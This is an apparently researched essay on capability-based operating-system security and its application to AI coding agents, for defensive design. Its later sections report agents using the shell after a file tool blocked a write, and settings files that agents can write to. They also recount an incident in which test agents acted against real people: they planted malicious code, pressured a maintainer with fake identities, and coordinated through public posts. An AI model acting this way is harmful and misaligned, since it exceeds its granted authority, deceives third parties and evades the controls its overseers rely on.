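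The result is also close to a best case. The hypothetical application protects itself against the services it uses, for example by encrypting its files before passing them to the disk service, and most existing programs don't do this. The researchers also had a stake in the result, since Heiser helped create seL4. They classified known Linux flaws but didn't count any that the new services might introduce.

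The 29% comes from moving services out of the kernel and giving each one few rights, so it doesn't measure the benefit of capabilities alone. Capabilities are a convenient way to limit those rights, but another microkernel could use access lists, and the study didn't compare the two.

### Capabilities inside the processor

CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, uses capabilities to control access to memory. An ordinary pointer is only a number, so a faulty program can change it and reach memory that belongs to something else. In CHERI's 64-bit version, a pointer also records the start and end of its memory region and what the program may do there. A separate tag bit marks the pointer as genuine, and the processor clears the tag if the program overwrites the pointer with ordinary data.

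A program can narrow such a pointer but can't widen it. If a program has a pointer to a 100-byte buffer and tries to write a 101st byte, the processor stops it. Narrowing a pointer is the kind of attenuation Dennis and Van Horn proposed, applied to pieces of memory as small as a single variable.

*Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020) assessed all the memory-safety flaws reported to Microsoft in 2019 and concluded that CHERI, combined with other measures, would reliably have stopped at least two thirds of them. In its default configuration, CHERI alone would have stopped 31%, and partial protection against the use of freed memory would have stopped another 24%.

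In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, Joly and Amar (2021) assessed CHERI theoretically and also wrote working exploits against CHERI software on an emulated processor. They explain that an attacker can't forge a pointer but may be able to move a genuine one to where the program expects another. The program then uses a valid capability for the wrong purpose, much as the invoice agent does when it uses its capability for one supplier to pay another's bill.

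#### CHERI in an operating-system kernel

Li and colleagues tested the idea on 439 reported kernel flaws, 338 from Linux and 101 from FreeBSD, a related system. At least two people analysed each flaw to decide whether CHERI would have blocked it. The result depends heavily on revocation, here meaning invalidating every remaining pointer to a piece of memory once the program releases it.

| Type of flaw | Number | Blocked without revocation | Blocked with revocation |
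|---|---|---|---|
| Access outside a memory region | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Use of an invalid pointer | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Use of memory after its release | 113 | 0 | 113 |
| Use of memory before it has a proper value | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong or missing permission check | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **439** | **154 (35%)** | **267 (61%)** |

The lower figure applies to CHERI's version of FreeBSD now, because its kernel can't revoke pointers. To revoke a pointer, the system has to keep the released memory out of use while it searches for copies of the pointer. A kernel allocates and releases memory so often that Li and colleagues are unsure whether a practical method exists.

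CHERI blocked none of the 36 flaws in permission checks. It can stop a driver from reading beyond a buffer, but it can't determine whether a user should be allowed to disconnect a disk. A company that ran its agents on CHERI processors would be better protected against hostile files that exploit memory errors, but it would still need its own rules about who can make payments.

The kernel can also grant CHERI capabilities that are too broad. In 401 places, drivers and other kernel code requested a pointer to a physical address and received one covering the kernel's whole map of physical memory. Developers had changed 107 of these requests to return a pointer to a single page. The other pointers were just as unforgeable, but they barely restricted which physical memory the code could access.

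### Adapting programs one at a time

Capsicum adds capabilities to FreeBSD without replacing the rest of the system. A program first opens the files and connections it needs, then enters a mode in which it can no longer open anything by name. From then on, it can use only the file descriptors it holds, and each of those can have its own limits, such as allowing reads but not writes.

Capsicum's developers, at Cambridge and Google, tried it on existing programs and counted the lines they had to change. `tcpdump`, which displays network traffic, was a good candidate because it interprets untrusted data, as an agent does when it reads a supplier's PDF. Changing a few lines was enough to restrict `tcpdump` after it had opened the network device. But `tcpdump` also looks up the names of the computers it sees, and the standard lookup code needed to open files and network connections, which the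 restrictions blocked.

The compression program `gzip` needed about 400 lines of code because the developers had to separate the part that opens files from the part that processes them. The Chromium browser needed only about 100 because it already ran web pages in separate processes. Chromium's Windows sandbox, which relied on access control lists, had more than 22,000 lines.

This is one of the fairer comparisons between the two models because the browser is the same in both. It measures programming effort, though, and the two sandboxes could differ considerably in how many attacks they would stop. The Windows code may also do things that the experimental Capsicum version did not.

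### Why capability systems stayed rare

Early hardware gave capabilities a reputation for slowness. In 1981, Intel introduced the 432, a processor that checked capabilities whenever a program used an object. It ran several times slower than ordinary processors of the time, but much of the slowness had other causes. The chip had no data cache and few places to hold temporary values, and its compiler used a slow protected call even when an ordinary one would have worked. Customers saw only that the 432 was slow, and it failed commercially.

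Microkernels had a similar setback. When a program asks Linux for a service, the processor switches into privileged mode and back. With a microkernel, the service is a separate program. Both programs call the kernel, which doubles the number of switches, and the processor also has to switch between the programs. Microkernels of the 1980s did this slowly, and IBM's Workplace OS became what Biggs and colleagues call a $2 billion debacle. The L4 family, which includes seL4, later cut a round trip between programs to between 500 and 800 processor cycles, a fraction of a microsecond.

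Existing software remained a problem even after kernels became faster. Most programs expect to open any file by name, and developers have to change the ones that can't work without this authority. CHERI makes the transition easier because most C code needs only small changes or none. Li and colleagues report that converting the FreeBSD kernel to use CHERI pointers throughout took seven months and about 17,000 changed lines, after years of preparatory work. Device drivers often needed only a couple of lines each. CHERI also requires new processors. Filardo, Laurie and colleagues (2024) list two industrial designs, Arm's Morello and Microsoft's CHERIoT.

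Buyers and sellers had little reason to bear these costs. Karger and Schell observe that most vendors said customers would not pay for high security, while customers said vendors had never offered it in a mainstream product. Optional security features also fared badly, because programmers who didn't know about them wrote software that didn't work with them. Honeywell avoided this by including its improvements to Multics in the standard product, so every application had to run with them.

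### What the historical comparison cannot separate

Multics and Linux have long lists of known flaws, while seL4 has a formal proof of correctness. But these systems differ in much more than their access model, so the comparison doesn't show that capabilities resist escalation better than rings.

| System | Privileged code | How it controls access | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multics, early 1970s | About 54,000 lines | Rings and access lists | Attacks on working machines |
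| Linux, 2018 | 26 million lines | Two levels, user accounts and flags | Reported flaws |
| seL4 | About 9,000 lines | Capabilities | Proofs, and estimates based on Linux flaws |
| FreeBSD on CHERI | A full kernel | Capabilities for memory, with ordinary Unix permissions | Estimates based on Linux and FreeBSD flaws |

A kernel of 9,000 lines would probably have fewer flaws than one of 26 million even if both used access lists. Biggs and colleagues' results partly separate out the effect of verification, because eliminating 12 of the 45 flaws that the new design removed required a verified kernel. No one has verified an otherwise identical kernel that uses rings, so the rest of the difference could come from capabilities, small size or the separation of services.

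Multics had almost no buffer overflows, one of the most common flaws in later systems, but rings had little to do with this. Karger and Schell attribute it to features including a programming language that tracked the maximum length of text and hardware that prevented data from running as code. Capabilities aren't the only way to prevent memory errors today. Li and colleagues estimate that CHERI's capability hardware, with revocation, would block 70% of a set of 234 flaws in Linux drivers. Rewriting the drivers in the memory-safe language Rust would block 84%, though it would take much more work.

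Linux runs on billions of devices, and thousands of people look for its flaws. Far fewer people examine seL4 or CHERI's version of FreeBSD, so the small number of reported attacks on them is weak evidence that they are secure. Karger and Schell make the same point about hired testers, whose failure to break in shows only that those testers found nothing. A proof doesn't depend on how many people have looked for flaws, but it covers only the kernel and only under its assumptions.

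The officers who attacked Multics broke into working machines, but most of the figures in favour of capabilities come from researchers who read descriptions of old flaws and judged what would have happened with capabilities in place. If CHERI had blocked an easy route in 2019, some attackers would have looked for another, and the estimates don't count the flaws they might have found.

The most direct evidence about the access models concerns how much damage a flaw can cause, not how many flaws there are. On Multics, Unix and Linux, attackers who controlled one privileged component could usually control everything, because the component already had that authority. A service on seL4 has only the rights that its capabilities give it, so an attacker who controls the service gains only those rights. This limit follows from the design, but it disappears if a developer gives the service capabilities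 for everything.

The two models can also be used together. seL4 runs in the processor's privileged mode, which on an x86 machine is ring 0, and every other program runs in a less privileged mode. Without that boundary, a program could write its own entries into the kernel's capability tables. The privilege levels protect the kernel from the programs, and the capabilities determine what each program can do. seL4 needs only two levels because it uses capabilities for what Multics did with its middle rings.

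## Whether the limits hold in agents now in use

Many programmers already give agents broad access to their computers. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are coding agents that programmers start from a command line. They edit files, run shell commands, fetch web pages and start sub-agents. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) examines which of an operating system's protections such agents have.

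They found that whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the person who started the agent, "in effect at ring 0". Ring 0 is an analogy here, since the processor still runs these programs in ring 3 and an agent started from an ordinary account can't rewrite the kernel. But the agents have no less privileged level for untrusted material, so a line on a web page can lead to actions with the same authority as a user's request.

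### Which protections carried over

Li and colleagues listed 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks, in 19 groups such as files, memory and identity. They looked for a counterpart to each in the agents' documentation and source code and in published research. Because they started from textbooks rather than known attacks, they could also record protections that agents lack entirely.

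| Verdict | Meaning | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works in essentially the same way | 11 | Reading a file |
| Degraded | Exists, but protection depends on the model's compliance or on a check that another route avoids | 26 | Keeping file access inside one folder |
| Missing | The researchers found no counterpart | 65 | A memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | Exists, but behaves differently | 14 | An activity log that the agent writes itself |

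Of the 11 mechanisms that carried over, seven are ordinary functions. The other four are protections, including sandboxes and virtual machines, that act at the boundary between the agent and the computer. None of the eight mechanisms for identity and privilege carried over intact.

The figure of 65 is only a rough guide to security. It gives a missing debugger the same weight as missing privilege levels, and it counts some gaps twice. For example, Linux's limits on groups of processes appear under both isolation and resource accounting. The evidence is also uneven, because 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on the researchers' analysis alone. They tested 25 mechanisms. Sixteen behaved as expected, seven needed a more precise description, and two were reclassified from missing to degraded.

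### What the experiments found

The thirteen experiments ran in isolated containers with no route to the internet. All three agents used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and no user was present. In some runs a script replaced the model, which showed whether the software would block an action whatever a model chose to do. In others the model made its own choices, usually in five runs per product. Li and colleagues tested each product's permission modes separately, from the default to a bypass mode that switches off most protections.

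Access checks were built into individual tools rather than applied to the whole process. Even in bypass mode, Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the project folder, but its shell tool can still write there. When asked to write a file outside the folder, the model used the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

Codex CLI and Claude Code also let the shell write outside the folder in bypass mode. In more restrictive modes, Codex CLI's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt both worked. The bypass results for these two products therefore mainly show what happens after a user turns the protection off. Many of the file-problem reports discussed earlier show that users do this.

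Network access had a similar gap. The built-in web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which machine they are contacting, but the shell does not. When left to choose, the model reached an internal machine in five of five runs with Codex CLI and one of five with Gemini CLI, and it never tried with Claude Code. Since the model was the same, the difference probably comes from the instructions and tools each product supplies. The lack of attempts with Claude Code doesn't show that it would have blocked one.

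In all 45 runs, across three products and three modes, a sub-agent could write outside the project's folder exactly when its parent could. The test covered no other permission. Inheriting permissions this way satisfies the rule that a sub-agent may not have more permissions than its parent, but it would give the formatting agent every permission the invoice agent has.

Some other results would weaken any check that relies on the agent's own records or secrets. When resuming a saved session, all three products accepted a forged record as a message from the user. This would undermine a system such as IntentCap, in which only the user's request can set a destination, if it took the request from that record. Programs could also read secrets belonging to the same user's other programs. When the researchers asked the model to read one of these secrets, it revealed the secret in 9 of 15 runs. A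 capability token stored in the same place would be just as exposed.

These findings apply to particular versions of three products, with one model and nobody present to answer a prompt. The sample of five runs is also small, since a result of five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. Li and colleagues tested whether boundaries hold, not how often attacks succeed, so their figures can't be compared with the attack success rates for AgentCap or Progent.

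### Grading the limits by Anderson's requirements

Li and colleagues also graded common defences by Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. Their grades for four kinds of limit were:

| Limit | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | No | No | No |
| Tool-call hooks | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Capability layers | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Host sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |

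The grades for prompt rules are right, since hostile text can lead an agent to break a written rule, but the grades for hooks look too generous. A hook is code that runs before each tool call and can allow it, block it or change its arguments. The hook may run every time, but a single shell command can do almost anything, and a rule against one command can miss another with the same effect. For this reason, Li and colleagues classify hooks and permission rules as degraded in their own list of mechanisms. They also compare hooks to the wrappers that older systems put around kernel requests, which attackers could defeat by changing data between the check and the action. When the agent has an open shell, "partly" would be a fairer grade for "always invoked". A hook also isn't tamper-proof if the agent can edit the file that contains its rules. In bypass mode, all three products could write to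 their own settings files, though the researchers didn't test whether the changes took effect.

Capability layers deserve their first "yes" only if, as AgentCap assumes, an attacker can't reach a tool by another route, such as a shell. The grade therefore fits a research design installed with no way around it, not the permission modes and lists of allowed tools in current products, which Li and colleagues rate as degraded. "Partly" is reasonable for verifiability because comparing a token with a request takes little code, but verifying how a system decided which document a value came from is harder.

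A host sandbox gets full marks partly because the researchers define the third requirement as whether someone can check the policy in advance. Anderson instead required the mechanism to be small enough to analyse and test completely. A policy such as "no writing outside this folder" is easy to check, but an ordinary Linux container relies on the Linux kernel to enforce it, and that kernel is far too large to meet Anderson's requirement. A sandbox on a verified kernel such as seL4 would come much closer.

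### When the sandbox holds and the agent still does harm

Even a boundary that works perfectly can allow too much. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found this out in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test, run 122 times with seven models, in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network. AISI gave the agents open internet access to download tools and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

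In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. A human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

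The task needed only the ability to download tools, but the open connection gave agents excess authority by also letting them create accounts, post code and write to strangers. The agents didn't break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, and there was no privilege escalation on AISI's side because its network rules allowed the traffic. The malicious code was an attempt at escalation on other people's machines. If the maintainer had accepted it, the agent might have gained authority there that nobody had granted.

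A shorter list of permitted websites might not have prevented this. People download tools from GitHub and also post code there, so a rule that names only the site allows both. A capability to fetch particular packages through a server that AISI controls would have allowed the downloads without the posts.

The open connection also linked agents that were supposed to work independently, because agents in separate sandboxes could all write to the same website. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

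Better instructions would have helped, but not reliably. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving real people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated repeats of the test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so a limit that depends on the model recognizing harm can fail even when the model does recognize it. Models from other developers gave similar results.

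The actions began on 25 July, but the first alert came on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its evaluations before resuming most of its tests around the start of October. AISI (2026) has since argued that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Bhushan's *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (2026) calls the AISI case an "authority failure" and contrasts it with "containment failure" at other organizations, where isolation itself failed.

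### An outer boundary with specific permissions inside

A capability check can distinguish a good payment from a bad one when both use an approved connection, which a sandbox can't do. But the check is useless if the agent can bypass it, and a sandbox can prevent that. Existing systems already combine the two approaches. Microsoft adds lists of allowed tools to its rings, and seL4 uses two processor levels together with capabilities.

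The invoice company could combine them as follows:

1. It runs the invoice agent in a container that can contact only a gateway on another machine.
2. It keeps the bank credentials and the ledger password behind the gateway, never in the container.
3. The gateway makes a payment only if the agent presents a payee capability for that bill.
4. The formatting agent gets its own container and its own permissions, with no right to pay.

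The container ensures that every payment request goes through the gateway, which a capability layer can't guarantee by itself. The container still needs a connection to the language model, but this can go through a relay too. Li and colleagues used such a relay in their experiments, and it also kept the model's access key out of the container.

| What the agent tries | Outer boundary | Specific permissions |
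|---|---|---|
| Change files on the host computer through the shell | Blocks | Don't apply |
| Log in to the bank directly with a password from an old message | Blocks | Don't apply |
| Pay a stranger named in a PDF | Allows | Block |
| Post on a site from which it may only download | Allows, if the rule names only the site | Block |
| Tell the clerk, falsely, that a supplier has changed banks | Allows | Allow |

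A tier check could be part of the outer boundary, for example by keeping mail-sorting agents away from every payment tool. But only a sandbox or a separate machine closes the shell route.

It would be a mistake to multiply the two layers' failure rates. If each layer missed 10% of all attacks, one might expect the pair to miss 1%. But suppose that, for attacks of type *t*, the outer boundary lets through a share *o*(*t*), and the inner permissions let through a share *i*(*t*) of those. The share that gets past both is

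*o*(*t*) × *i*(*t*).

An attack that changes the payee always gets past the outer boundary (*o*(*t*) = 1), because the payment uses an approved connection. If the inner permissions miss 10% of these attacks, the whole system also misses 10%. The outer boundary is still useful against other attacks.

Li and colleagues argue that most existing defences protect an agent's boundary but not its interior. They want rules that prevent a file or tool result from authorizing an action by itself, and a limit on the authority an agent holds by default. AgentCap partly meets the first requirement by checking where an argument came from. Starting an agent with no permissions and adding them for each task would meet the second, but someone would have to decide which permissions each task needs.

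### What a flaw in the checking software costs

This design puts a lot of trust in the gateway, and the cost of a flaw depends on where it is.

If the container fails, the agent can reach whatever is on the host machine, but the bank credentials are elsewhere, so it still can't pay a stranger without the right capability. If one rule in the gateway is wrong, the other rules still apply. For instance, the early version of ScopeGate accepted an amount that wasn't a number, but the request still had to name an approved account.

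The worst case is that an attacker takes control of the gateway. The gateway holds the bank credentials, so the attacker can ignore the payee capabilities, and the outer boundary lets the gateway's traffic through. If the gateway also holds the passwords for e-mail, the ledger and the software release system, one flaw in it exposes them all, much as one faulty driver can expose a whole Linux kernel. The company can reduce the damage by giving each service its own small checking program that holds only that service's credentials. A daily limit enforced by the bank would cap the loss even if an attacker controlled the payment program, as long as the program's credentials can't raise the limit.

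Some products also use a second language model as a permission monitor. Li and colleagues tested the monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI with five kinds of failure each, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection. The products blocked the action in all ten cases, after one to three minutes of retries. The monitors also approved nearly all harmless actions (30 of 30 for Codex CLI, and 14 of the 15 that reached Claude Code's monitor). But both monitors read text that the agent controls, and the researchers didn't try to trick them into approving something harmful. The checks also use many tokens, about 6,000 of input each for Codex CLI and between 30,000 and 180,000 for Claude Code. Such a monitor could usefully warn about misleading e-mails, which fixed rules can't judge, but it shouldn't replace the gateway.

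### What remains unmeasured

The available results don't show how much protection the inner layer adds to the outer one, or whether capabilities stop more attacks than tiers do. *Ring-0 by Default* doesn't compare the two. Microsoft's figures for its rings measure speed. The attack tests of AgentCap and DelegateGuard used different tasks, models and policies, so differences between their results would mostly reflect differences between the tests.

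A direct comparison would give one model the same tasks and attacks under four arrangements: no limits, tiers alone, capabilities alone, and both. AgentDojo's banking tasks would be a reasonable start because they include payments to the wrong person. The people who write the policies would need equal time for each arrangement, since carefully written capabilities would probably beat default tiers regardless of which approach is better. Some runs should include an open shell, to distinguish failures where a check gives the wrong result from failures where the agent bypasses the check.

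The comparison should count successful attacks and the ordinary tasks the agent completes. It should also measure, as Ajar does, how much unneeded authority each arrangement allows. Researchers should then make each checking program fail and measure what an attacker could reach.

Short tests also don't measure the work of keeping policies up to date. Suppliers change banks, staff leave and new tools arrive, and a clerk with company bills to pay may widen a permission just to get them paid. A trial lasting several months could show whether a company keeps its permissions narrow or gradually turns them into the broad grants they were meant to replace.
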